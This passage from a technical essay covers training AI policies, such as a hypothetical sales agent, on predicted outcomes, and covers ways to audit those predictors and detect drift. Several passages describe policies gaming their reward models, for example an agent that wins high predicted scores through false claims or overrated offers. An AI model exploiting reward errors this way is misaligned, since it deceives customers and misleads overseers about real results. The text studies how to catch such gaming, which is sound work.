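Kuaishou also runs a recommender that uses a model similar to a language model to generate its choice of short videos. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training this recommender on a reward model with training it on observed user feedback. Relative to the previous system, time spent in the main app rose by 0.269% with the reward model and 0.299% with observed feedback. Comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and 0.9% with observed feedback, and forwards rose by 12.0% and 0.8%, respectively.

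The two rewards measured different things, so this isn't a clean test of prediction against observation. The reward model combined several goals. The observed reward counted a video as good if the user watched it for unusually long compared with videos of similar length, and as bad if the user marked it as disliked. Each policy improved most on roughly what its reward measured. The team warns that policies can exploit reward models, but the policy trained on one improved on every measure in this comparison. The team reports no uncertainty intervals for these results.

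Another of its experiments is more relevant to the first kind of failure, where the policy moves away from the training data. The team trained one policy on reactions to videos from the older recommender and another on a mixture that included videos chosen by OneRec, with about the same number of examples. Video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0% under the first policy, but rose by 0.7% and 6.4% under the second. The second policy's gain in watch time was smaller, at 0.6% compared with 1.1%. Feedback on the policy's own episodes seems to have helped overall. Kuaishou can collect such feedback within minutes, whereas the sales company would have to wait 90 days.

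### Overoptimization since 2022

Researchers call the general pattern *reward-model overoptimization*. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a cheap way to study it. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a smaller reward model to imitate it, and trained policies on the smaller one. Their curves, now the standard picture of the problem, show that the smaller model's score keeps rising as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the gold score rises at first and then levels off or falls.

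The gold model can score any answer immediately, so the researchers could see exactly where the curves separated. The sales company has no such model, so during training it sees only its predictor's score, which keeps rising.

Later work suggests that the turning point isn't fixed. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the reward model receives both the text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the text. After each policy update, the method trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring attempt at each task over the lowest-scoring one, without new human labels.

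This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on a chatbot benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%, after adjusting for answer length. On summaries of forum posts, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The policies ended up further from their starting point than those trained with a frozen reward model, yet they performed better. The hidden states seem essential, because when Huang and colleagues updated the reward model on its own scores without them, the win rate for summaries fell to 66.9%.

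A method of this kind has a gap when applied to late outcomes, because it uses no real outcomes. If f wrongly gives its highest predictions to emails with a deadline, the new training pairs repeat the mistake. The predictor also can't learn, for example, that a competitor has halved its price.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual defence is a penalty on the policy's divergence from its starting point, like the one in AdLlama's training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

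new probability of x ∝ old probability of x · e^(f(x)/β)

Suppose the starting policy offers a long free trial in 0.2% of conversations. As before, f rates those at 60% when the true figure is 25%, and it correctly rates all others at 30%. The formula then gives the following results:

| β | Share with a free trial | Average prediction | True signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
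| 0.10 | 4% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 43.4% | 27.8% |
| 0.03 | 98% | 59.3% | 25.1% |

A strong penalty nearly eliminates the damage, but it limits real improvements as much as it limits errors in f. If the free trial really did win 60% of customers, the same penalty would still hold it to 4% of conversations, and the company would miss almost all of the gain.

Divergence is also a poor measure of how much harm a change can do. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 0.02 to the divergence. A divergence of 10 is enough for a policy to always do something it originally did in one conversation out of 22,000.

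Developers can instead give the predicted outcome less weight relative to other goals, as Han and colleagues did. Han and colleagues also proposed counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this. It should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle, provided the helpfulness model is right where the Love model is wrong.

### Combining several predictors

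Another approach is to train several predictors and reward the policy with their average, or to lower the reward when they disagree. With five predictors whose errors are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.1 to 0.045. The overestimate for the highest-scoring of eight equally good attempts then falls from 0.14 to 0.06.

However, predictors trained on the same old conversations tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the overestimate falls only to 0.13. Disagreement between predictors is most useful for unfamiliar episodes, such as those with a 40% discount, where the models may extrapolate differently. But all five could learn that customers sign after discussing a start date, and they would then agree on the wrong prediction. In a 2024 paper that Ackermann and colleagues cite, Eisenstein and colleagues found that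 ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking in language models.

### Reweighting old labels toward the new policy

The company can also refit f so that old conversations count more if the current policy is likely to produce them. Each conversation gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x under the new policy / probability of x under the old policy

Suppose the old policy offered a 5% discount to one customer in 20, and the new policy offers it to half of customers. In a sample of 1,000 old conversations, the 50 with a discount each get a weight of 10, and the other 950 each get a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average describes the new mix, but it is only about as precise as an average of 190 unweighted conversations.

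For whole texts, the weight is a product of one factor per word, so a few texts can outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and penalize divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one.

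Over three runs with a small model that summarizes forum posts, the method raised the average win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold model. The reweighting's contribution is less clear. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the changed penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The changed penalty therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The rest may come from the new weights, which hardly differ from one another, or from chance. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

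The method needs the probability of each old episode under the policy that produced it. The company can compute this for an earlier language model, but not for human salespeople. The method also needs relevant episodes in the old data, so it doesn't work for the 40% discount, which has none.

Reweighting also assumes that an episode leads to the same outcome regardless of which policy produced it. This is reasonable when people judge a written summary, because they respond to the text. The assumption fails for the start dates, where 80% of the old customers signed because they had already decided to buy. No matter how heavily the company weights those conversations, their labels still yield a prediction of 80% for a policy that wins 30%.

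## Following a random sample of rewarded episodes to their outcomes

To check whether f is still accurate for the current policy, the company needs real outcomes of that policy's conversations. It may not be able to afford a label for every conversation, and it will want to retrain f on some of the labels. It therefore needs an *audit sample*, a random selection of rewarded episodes that it follows to their real outcomes and keeps out of f's training data.

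### Drawing the sample

For the sales agent, an audit could work like this:

1. When a conversation with a real customer ends, software adds it to the sample with a fixed probability, such as 1 in 20.
2. The company stores the conversation, f's prediction, the probability of selection, and the versions of the policy and of f.
3. After day 90, it records whether the customer signed, and phones the customer if its records are unclear.
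4. It keeps the label away from everyone who fits or adjusts f.

The company has to select conversations for the sample when they end, because someone who picks them in week six may prefer customers who still reply. It should also store the original prediction, because a new one made from today's customer database could use information that wasn't available when the conversation ended.

The version numbers matter because the policy changes thousands of times during a training run. If f is accurate in the first half of the run and 12 points too high in the second, the average error is 6 points, which describes neither half. The company can use the recorded versions to group the audited conversations by stage of training.

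Customers who don't answer the phone stay in the sample. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes are missing and 243 of the other 900 customers signed, the signing rate is between 24.3% and 34.3%. Replacing the missing 100 with customers who do answer would produce a single figure, but it could be too high, since people who bought the software may be more willing to take the call.

The audit must not affect the outcomes either. A phone call on day 60 could remind a customer to sign, and account managers who know which conversations are in the sample might try harder with those customers.

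### Oversampling high rewards

Errors among the highest predictions do the most damage, but a simple random sample contains few of these conversations. The company can select them with a higher probability and correct for this afterwards. Suppose it audits 500 out of 10,000 conversations, half of them from the 1,000 with the highest predictions:

| | Highest predictions | All others |
|---|---|---|
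| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Audited | 250 | 250 |
| Average prediction | 65% | 28% |
| Signed | 100 (40%) | 65 (26%) |
| Weight of each audited conversation | 4 | 36 |

Each audited conversation with a high prediction stands for 4 of the 10,000 conversations, and each of the others stands for 36. Customers signed in 100 of the audited conversations with high predictions and in 65 of the others, so the weighted signing rate is (100 × 4 + 65 × 36) / 10,000 = 27.4%. The average prediction for all 10,000 conversations is 31.7%, so f is 4.3 points too high on average. Without the weights, the signing rate would be 165 / 500 = 33%, and f would seem slightly too low.

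Oversampling lowers the standard error of the estimate for the top group from 6.9 points to 3.1, but raises the standard error of the overall signing rate from 2.0 points to 2.5.

The weight is always the inverse of the probability of selection, but the weighted outcomes can be averaged in two ways. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) describe both in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a study of newspaper subscribers. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the known total number of episodes, while the Hájek estimator divides it by the sum of the weights.

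The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators differ when the sample size is random. Suppose each of 1,000 conversations has a 10% chance of selection, and 110 are selected instead of the expected 100. If all 110 customers signed, Horvitz–Thompson would give a signing rate of 110%, while Hájek would give 100%. Horvitz–Thompson is correct on average over many samples. Hájek has a small bias that disappears in large samples, but it usually varies less, so it is more common in practice.

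No weight can correct for a selection probability of zero. If the company never audits conversations with predictions below 10%, it will not find customers to whom f wrongly assigned such low probabilities.

### Comparing alternatives for similar customers

An ordinary audit tests f's predictions one conversation at a time, but training uses the differences between attempts at the same task. If audited conversations in which the agent offered a free trial led to more contracts than those without, the agent may have offered trials to customers who were already more interested.

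To test the differences, the company has to randomize what customers receive. For some of them, the policy could write two opening emails, f could score both, and the company could send one at random. Suppose the company does this with 2,000 customers, and the higher prediction in each pair averages 42% and the lower 30%. If 33% of the customers who got the higher-rated email sign, and 30% of the others do, the measured advantage is 3 points instead of 12. Its standard error is about 2 points, so f clearly exaggerates the difference, and the higher-rated emails may be no better.

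For longer conversations, the company can randomize one decision, such as whether to mention a start date. This would reveal f's error about start dates before the policy learns to mention them to everyone, whereas an ordinary audit would reveal it only afterwards.

An audit sample measures how accurate the predictor f is, while an A/B test of the whole policy, such as AdLlama's, measures whether training improved outcomes. Suppose f's average prediction is 40%, but only 30% of the audited customers sign. The predictor is 10 points too high, but if the untrained agent signs 25% of similar customers, training still gained 5 points. Conversely, if f correctly predicts 30% and the untrained agent also signs 30%, training gained nothing.

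The company can combine the two by auditing conversations from both groups of an A/B test. For example, f might predict 27% for the untrained agent and 40% for the trained one, a gain of 13 points, when the real gain is 5 points.

### Using the predictions that nobody audited

Suppose the company wants to know the current policy's signing rate, and it has labels for 1,000 audited conversations and predictions for 100,000 others. The labels alone give an unbiased but noisy estimate, and the predictions may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines labels and predictions without making assumptions about how the predictor works.

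The average outcome equals the average prediction plus the average error:

E[Y] = E[f(x)] + E[Y − f(x)]

The company can estimate the first term from the N unaudited episodes and the second from the n audited ones. This gives the form that *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, uses to explain the method:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

If the average prediction is 35% and audited predictions are 8 points too high on average, the estimated signing rate is 27%. A systematic error in f shifts the average prediction and the average audited error by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. This requires the predictions and the audited errors to come from the same policy and period. The company can't combine this week's predictions with errors from conversations that ended three months ago, because f's error may have changed since.

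The two terms come from separate episodes, so their variances add up:

variance of the estimate = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

With very many unaudited episodes, the first part of the variance is close to zero. The labels alone would give a variance of Var(Y) / n. With a signing rate of 30%, Var(Y) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the variance of the error is 0.15, the company can get the same precision with 0.15/0.21, or about 71%, of the labels, which means 714 instead of 1,000.

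That requires a fairly good predictor. The earlier predictor, with a Brier score of 0.193, also has an error variance of about 0.193, and the saving is only 8%.

The same arithmetic applies to checking f. The company could subtract the average prediction for all conversations from the signing rate of the audited ones, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 labels. If it instead subtracts each audited conversation's prediction from its outcome and averages the results, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, because the subtraction removes some of the variation between customers.

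#### When the predictions are poor

The method can backfire if f no longer predicts who signs. Suppose f's predictions have a variance of 0.04 but are uncorrelated with who signs. The variance of the error is then 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and the company needs 19% more labels than if it had ignored f.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a factor λ that controls how much the predictions count:

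estimate = average audited outcome + λ · (average unaudited prediction − average audited prediction)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. In either case the expected value is correct, because the two average predictions differ only by chance. For a simple average, the variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) · (1 + n/N)]

The covariance is zero for the useless predictor, so λ is zero and the predictions don't make the estimate worse. In practice the company estimates λ from the audited episodes, so this guarantee holds only approximately unless many episodes are audited.

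The same method works with oversampling if the company weights each audited error by the inverse of its selection probability. In the table above, the errors average −25 points in the top group and −2 points elsewhere, for a weighted average of −4.3. Adding this to the average prediction of 31.7% gives 27.4% again. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic note that a special case of their estimate is a standard method for missing data. An audit meets that method's main requirement by design, because the company knows the probability that any label is missing.

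### How online platforms validate long-run predictions

Online platforms have a similar problem when they want to know within a week or two whether a product change, such as a new ranking algorithm, will keep users for months. Many use a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run signals such as clicks and return visits. They calculate it for users with and without the change, and the difference between the two averages is the predicted long-run effect.

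Yang and colleagues explain that the standard argument for this requires two assumptions in addition to a properly randomized experiment. The first, *surrogacy*, is that the short-run signals capture the whole effect of the change on the outcome. The second, *comparability*, is that the signals predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the older data. Comparability fails for the sales agent that delights customers with false claims.

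The largest public check comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined tests of personalization algorithms with 1,098 treatment groups. Their index predicted the daily average of the outcome measure over 63 days from a weighted sum of its values on each of a user's first 14 days. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

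This sounds better than it is, because about 79% of the measured effects weren't statistically significant. A rule that never found any effect would have matched the two-month result about 79% of the time. The index identified 65% of the changes that deserved a launch, meaning those with a significant positive effect at two months, and 79% of the launches it recommended were justified by that standard. For every 100 justified launches, it would therefore have found 65 and added about 17 unjustified ones. None of the unjustified launches had a significantly negative effect at two months.

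Zhang and colleagues argue that speed can make up for the missed launches. About 53% more two-week tests would bring the same total benefit, and the shorter cycle allows up to four times as many tests. This assumes the additional ideas are as good as the old ones. The argument doesn't apply to a policy in training, which changes in whatever way raises the prediction.

#### Noise that both measurements share

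Some of the agreement at Netflix may also come from chance differences between users. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic viewers, it will look better after both 14 and 63 days even if the new algorithm does nothing. The two measures also overlap, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) suggest exposing this problem by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. No real effects remain after the reshuffle, yet the short-run and long-run "effects" are still strongly related. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other, and check whether the two still agree.

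Platforms can also judge a metric by the decisions it leads to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix estimated the total long-run gain from different launch rules across 123 past tests. A new proxy metric did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it.

#### What the workshop found

Sigerson and colleagues report on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The participants largely agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run effects, and that published work probably exaggerates the problem because reversals are interesting. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor, the short-run effect on the same measure. But the participants mostly judged predictors by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

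The exceptions they list have something in common:

- Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more than the control group after a year.
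- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group after three months.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

In each case, lower quality increased activity in the short run. Such changes may be rare among the ideas that product teams test, but a policy trained on early activity would tend to find them. One participant raised a related problem, which the workshop called metric gaming. A platform might learn from past experiments that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity at 7 days would rise, but it would no longer predict activity at 60 days as it had before.

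#### Learning effects from past experiments

A surrogate index usually learns from records of ordinary users, whose short-run and long-run behaviour may have a common cause. On a streaming service, people with more free time watch more this week and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain that such an index overstates the benefit of getting people to watch more. It can even get the sign wrong, for example if a change greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those close to leaving.

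The proposed remedy is to learn from past randomized experiments, where chance assigned the treatment, so free time can't explain the differences between groups. The index then reflects how retention changed after a treatment changed viewing.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found that predicting outcomes can be quite different from predicting treatment effects. In daily results from 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, treatment effects followed a different trend over time from the outcomes themselves (p = 0.000023). A method that learned directly from past effects predicted day-55 effects from the first 20 days of data more accurately than one that predicted each group's outcome and took the difference.

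Each model was tested on the next 50 experiments in date order, which resembles a backtest. But the test left no gap after the training experiments, so a company working at the time might not yet have had all the training outcomes.

#### Which experiments run long

Platforms can only check an index on experiments that ran long enough, and these aren't a random selection. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large in either direction, and reserve the longest comparisons for the most important changes. Because experiments on obviously bad changes end soonest, there is little evidence on whether an index predicts large losses as well as it predicts gains.

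The sales company could introduce the same bias. If it abandons a version of the policy after a bad first week, it should still follow that version's audited conversations to day 90. Otherwise it will test f only on policies that looked good early.

The workshop participants agreed that a platform needs to run at least some long experiments to validate an index, and that even a few are valuable. They also warned that such validations often have too little statistical power to detect a violated assumption, so "no significant difference" between predicted and real results may just mean that the test was small.

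### Checking a trained policy after 18 months

Yang and colleagues come closest to fully checking a policy trained on predicted outcomes. Their policy decided which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount, with the aim of raising revenue over three years.

In August 2018, the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 sampled subscribers. Subscribers who seemed likely to cancel had a higher chance of getting the discount, but no one was certain to get it or to miss it. The researchers predicted each subscriber's long-run revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, then trained a policy on these predictions.

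After 18 months, the researchers could train a second policy on real 18-month revenue and compare it with the one trained on predicted 18-month revenue. They knew each subscriber's probability of a discount, so without running either policy, they could weight the data to estimate what each would have earned.

The policy trained on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the one trained on real revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Training on revenue from the first one to six months, without predicting later revenue, brought no detectable gain over giving nobody a discount.

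The timing of the signals also mattered. Predictions based on only one month of data gave an estimate of the discount's effect that clearly differed from the real effect, and the resulting policy was not significantly better than offering no discounts. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the first month of data didn't include subscribers' reactions when the price went back up. Similarly, a sales predictor that uses only the conversation has no information about what happens in the next 90 days.

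Yang and colleagues conclude that their data rule out large losses from using predictions. Whether $24 is large depends on the policy's gain, which they put at $40 per subscriber over three years, but that figure is itself a prediction. The comparison is imprecise partly because only the 28% of subscribers on whom the policies disagreed can affect the result. It also appears to use a test set of 20% of subscribers, which would include only about 160 who had received the discount. Sigerson and colleagues likewise cite this comparison as having low statistical power.

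The task was also much easier than the sales agent's. The policy could only choose between giving a discount and not giving one, and the training data contained examples of both. It couldn't invent a 40% discount or tell subscribers something false.

In July 2019, the newspaper ran a second experiment with six different offers, using the first policy but with some randomness in who got an offer. The randomness kept producing the evidence needed to compare alternatives, much as the randomly chosen emails did. The researchers found signs that the relationship between subscribers' characteristics and the offers' effects had changed since the first experiment, and they trained the next policy only on the new data.

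### When people act on the predictions

An audit can mislead if account managers see f's predictions and give extra help to customers with high ones. With that help, 60% of the customers with a long free trial might sign, as f predicts, instead of 25%. The audit would then show no error in f, and the policy would keep earning high rewards for the free trial even though the managers' help caused the additional customers to sign.

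Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied the same problem with a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments that help high-risk patients, fewer of these patients return, and the model's warnings look like false alarms even if they were correct.

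To solve this, evaluators ask how likely the patient was to return if given a follow-up appointment and how likely if not, rather than whether the patient returned. If appointments are partly randomized with known probabilities, evaluators can use those probabilities to weight the observed outcomes and estimate both likelihoods. Without randomization, they have to estimate how doctors decide and assume that they have recorded everything relevant to those decisions. This becomes harder as doctors follow the model more closely, because hardly any high-risk patients then go without an appointment.

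Feng and colleagues compared several methods in simulations where patients' risk suddenly changed. A method that ignored the doctors' reactions was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, partly because the follow-ups had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Randomization sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up, but slowed it down when the change affected those without one, because doctors left to themselves arranged few follow-ups and so produced more data on patients without one.

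A simpler option for the sales company is to hide the predictions from its account managers, because the reward predictor is useful even if they never see them. If managers need the predictions, the company can withhold extra help from a random fifth of the high-rated customers and give each of them a weight of 5 in the audit. The audit then shows how well the conversation works without extra help, which is what the reward should measure.

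### Auditing and retraining compete for labels

The company can't use the labels in the audit sample to improve f, though these labels would improve it most because they come from the current policy. If the company gets 1,000 labels a quarter and uses half of them for retraining, the standard error of its estimate of f's average error rises from about 1.2 to 1.7 points.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) shows how to use the same labels to train a predictor and to measure its errors. The company could divide its 1,000 labelled conversations into five parts, train a predictor on four of them, and measure its errors on the fifth. It would repeat this for each part, so that every labelled conversation gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The company can then use the errors to correct the average prediction for unlabelled conversations. Zrnic and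 Candès found that this gives consistently more precise estimates than reserving some of the labels for training.

This solves only part of the problem for a company checking a reward. It gives a good estimate of how often the current policy succeeds, but the errors come from five slightly different predictors, and the company would probably use a sixth, fitted to all 1,000 labels, as the reward. More importantly, training will push the next policy to exploit that predictor's mistakes, and the company can't measure how many it exploits using labels from the previous policy's conversations.

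The company can reduce the conflict by using labels first to audit f and then to train its successor. Conversations that ended after the company froze f provide a fair test of f, even if their labels later help to fit the successor. So once the company has retired f and recorded the audit results, it can release those labels for training. It can't also use them to test the successor, so it needs to hold back other labels for a test before the successor gives any rewards. It also needs a new audit sample from the policy that the successor trains.

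The company should also choose at random which labels to release and which to hold back. If it retrained on every conversation with a long free trial because f was worst at those, it would have none left to check whether the retraining had worked.

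## How many late labels it takes to detect drift

Suppose f predicts that 30% of the current policy's customers will sign, but the true rate is 25%. In a small audit sample, chance can move the signing rate by several points, so the company needs enough labels to tell a 5-point prediction error from random variation.

The simplest test waits for a fixed number n of mature labels and then compares the signing rate with the prediction once. If f is right and the outcomes are independent, the sample's signing rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the predicted rate. The company might raise an alarm if the signing rate is more than 1.645 standard errors below p, which happens by chance 5% of the time. If it also wants an 80% chance of catching a real error of size δ (this chance is the test's *power*), the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors lower. Setting δ equal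 to the sum of these two distances gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

where z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.84. With p = 0.3, a 5-point error takes about 520 labels, and the company raises the alarm if fewer than 26.7% of the audited customers sign. Because δ is squared, a 2-point error takes about 3,250 labels. With only 100 labels, the company would miss a 5-point error about 70% of the time.

Subtracting each prediction from its outcome reduces the number of labels needed from 520 to about 480 for the predictor with a Brier score of 0.193.

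### Rare and correlated outcomes

It is fairer to compare errors of the same proportion, because a 5-point error would be enormous for an outcome that happens 1% of the time. Compared this way, rare outcomes need more labels, even though p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero. A true rate of 25% is one sixth below a prediction of 30%. If f predicts 1% and the true rate is again one sixth lower, the test needs about 22,000 labels. For an outcome as rare as the Love reactions at Meta, which users give to 0.1% of messages, it needs about 220,000. Meta collects that many easily, but a sales company doesn't. The number of labels needed depends roughly on the number of successes, and the expected number is between about 150 and 220 in all three tests.

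Labels also carry less information if outcomes tend to go the same way. Suppose the agent talks to 20 departments at each client company, and departments of the same company share a budget. If m is the number of conversations per company and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the required number of labels grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so about 1,510 labels are needed instead of 520. Those 1,510 conversations have an *effective sample size* of 520. Even a weak correlation matters because each conversation is correlated with 19 others.

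Adding conversations at the same companies eventually stops helping. With 50 client companies and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 50/0.1 = 500, which is too small for 80% power to detect a 5-point error, however many departments are audited. Auditing one conversation at each of 520 companies would be better than auditing 20 at each of 76.

The extreme case is an event that affects every customer, such as a competitor's price cut. More conversations from the same quarter then don't help, as with backtests.

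### Errors in ranking and at the top

The test so far checks f's average prediction. To check the predicted differences between attempts, the company can use the earlier experiment that sent each customer one of two emails at random. The difference between two halves of a sample has four times the variance of the overall average, so detecting a 5-point error in the predicted difference takes about 2,080 customers. The differences are also smaller than the predictions, so smaller errors matter. If f predicts an advantage of 4 points and the real one is 2, the company needs about 13,000 customers to detect the error.

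Ranking tests also need many labels. AdLlama's reward model picked the better of two texts 57% of the time. It takes about 320 pairs with one success and one failure to distinguish that accuracy from chance. If 30% of attempts succeed independently, only 42% of pairs have one of each, so the test needs about 1,500 outcomes.

Errors among the highest predictions can be hard to detect from the overall average. Suppose f is 5 points too high only for the top-scored tenth of conversations, where it predicts 65% on average. This moves the overall average by half a point, which takes about 52,000 labels to detect. Testing the top group separately takes about 560 labels from that group, or about 5,600 in total if the company samples all conversations equally. Oversampling the top group brings the total closer to 560, provided the company knows in advance which group to test.

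A general calibration test checks the whole range of predictions, so it has less power to detect any particular error. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) develops such a test for medical models. The test groups patients by predicted risk and checks for a smooth pattern in the gaps between predicted and observed events. When predictions were too extreme across the whole range, it detected the problem in 99% of simulations with 2,000 patients. When only the top 2% of patients by predicted risk were affected, and their true risk was 40% below the prediction, it detected the error in 42% of simulations with 1,000 patients. When their true risk was 20% below the prediction, it detected the error in 62% of simulations with 5,000 patients. The last two detection rates fell by more than half with only ten groups, because the affected patients then shared a group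 with many others.

### False alarms

The company won't want to wait for all 520 labels before looking, but each look adds a chance of a false alarm. If it tests each week's new labels at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it instead retests the whole sample as it grows, the tests share data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly. Ebrahim found that ten looks at the 5% level led to a false alarm in 21% of simulations.

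One remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the looks. With 0.5% for each of ten looks, Ebrahim's false-alarm rate fell to 3%, lower than necessary because the division ignores the overlap between looks. At this stricter threshold, a single test needs about 980 labels to catch a 5-point error with 80% power, nearly twice as many as at the 5% level.

The problem gets worse if the company doesn't know how many times it will look. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried spreading the allowance over an endless series of looks. If each look gets half as much as the one before, a 5% allowance leaves 0.005% for the tenth. They found that with this scheme the confidence interval didn't shrink as data accumulated.

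Faulty records can also cause false alarms. In Ebrahim's simulations with 1,000 patients, multiplying one patient's input by four raised the false-alarm rate of one standard test from about 5% to 12%, and doing so for ten patients raised it to 63%. The grouped test was less affected, with rates of 5.6% and 9.7%, but grouping did not protect against wrong outcomes. When Ebrahim erased the events of the ten highest-risk patients, the grouped test rejected the model 67% of the time. A company that files contracts under the wrong customers could get similar false alarms, so it should check its records before it retrains f.

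### Comparing the new error with the old one

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that the company can repeat after every label. The version for an absolute increase in error works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of error, a tolerance for how much it may increase, and a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%.
2. From labelled old episodes, calculate an upper bound on the old average error. This happens once, and might use up 2.5% of the 5%.
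3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began. The method for this bound must keep the chance that it is *ever* too high, at any point in the series, below the remaining 2.5%.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so the chance of one is at most 5%, no matter how often the company checks or when it stops. The new episodes don't have to come from a stable distribution. This matters when a policy is changing, although Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that only some ways of calculating the lower bound remain valid in that case.

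The fewer old labels the test uses, the larger an increase in error must be before the test can detect it. In one simulation, 1,000 old labels put the upper bound on a classifier's error rate about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test could signal drift only when the new measured error rate exceeded the old one by more than about 7.5 points plus the uncertainty in the new rate. A sales company with years of mature labels can easily shrink the 2.5-point margin by using more of them.

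The error measure has to be bounded, which rules out the log score unless the company keeps predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. The Brier score is bounded, but it can improve when drift makes f overpredict. Suppose f predicts 30% for everyone and 30% of customers sign, so the expected Brier score is 0.21. After the competitor's price cut, only 20% sign while f still predicts 30%. The expected score is now 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1² = 0.17, which is better than before, because an outcome with a probability of 20% is easier to predict than one with a probability of 30%. A monitor that looks for a worsening Brier score would miss this drift. To detect overprediction, the company can monitor the prediction minus the outcome, which lies between −1 and 1. Its average would rise from 0 to 0.1 in this example.

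Setting a tolerance keeps harmless changes from causing alarms. In an experiment with distorted handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that shifting the digits consistently harmed a classifier, while blurring them did not. A test for any change in the images would have reacted to both. Similarly, the company doesn't need an alarm each time the policy writes a new kind of email, only when f misjudges the results.

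Old successes can hide a new problem in the running average. If f is accurate for the first 1,000 labels and then becomes 10 points too high, the average error doesn't reach 5 points until another 1,000 labels have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the option of starting a new test at every label and raising the alarm as soon as any test does. The company can then no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm to δ, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ labels. With δ = 0.05, that is only 20 labels. Guaranteeing an average wait of at least 10,000 labels requires δ = 0.0001.

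### Betting against the predictor

A betting game is the easiest way to see how many labels such a test needs. A gambler who believes the true rate is 25% starts with $1 and stakes everything on each audited outcome, at odds that are fair if f's prediction of 30% is right. The gambler's money is multiplied by 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 if the customer signs and by 0.75/0.70 = 1.07 if not.

If the true rate is 30%, the average factor is 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 1.07 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game to at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the gambler's money after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

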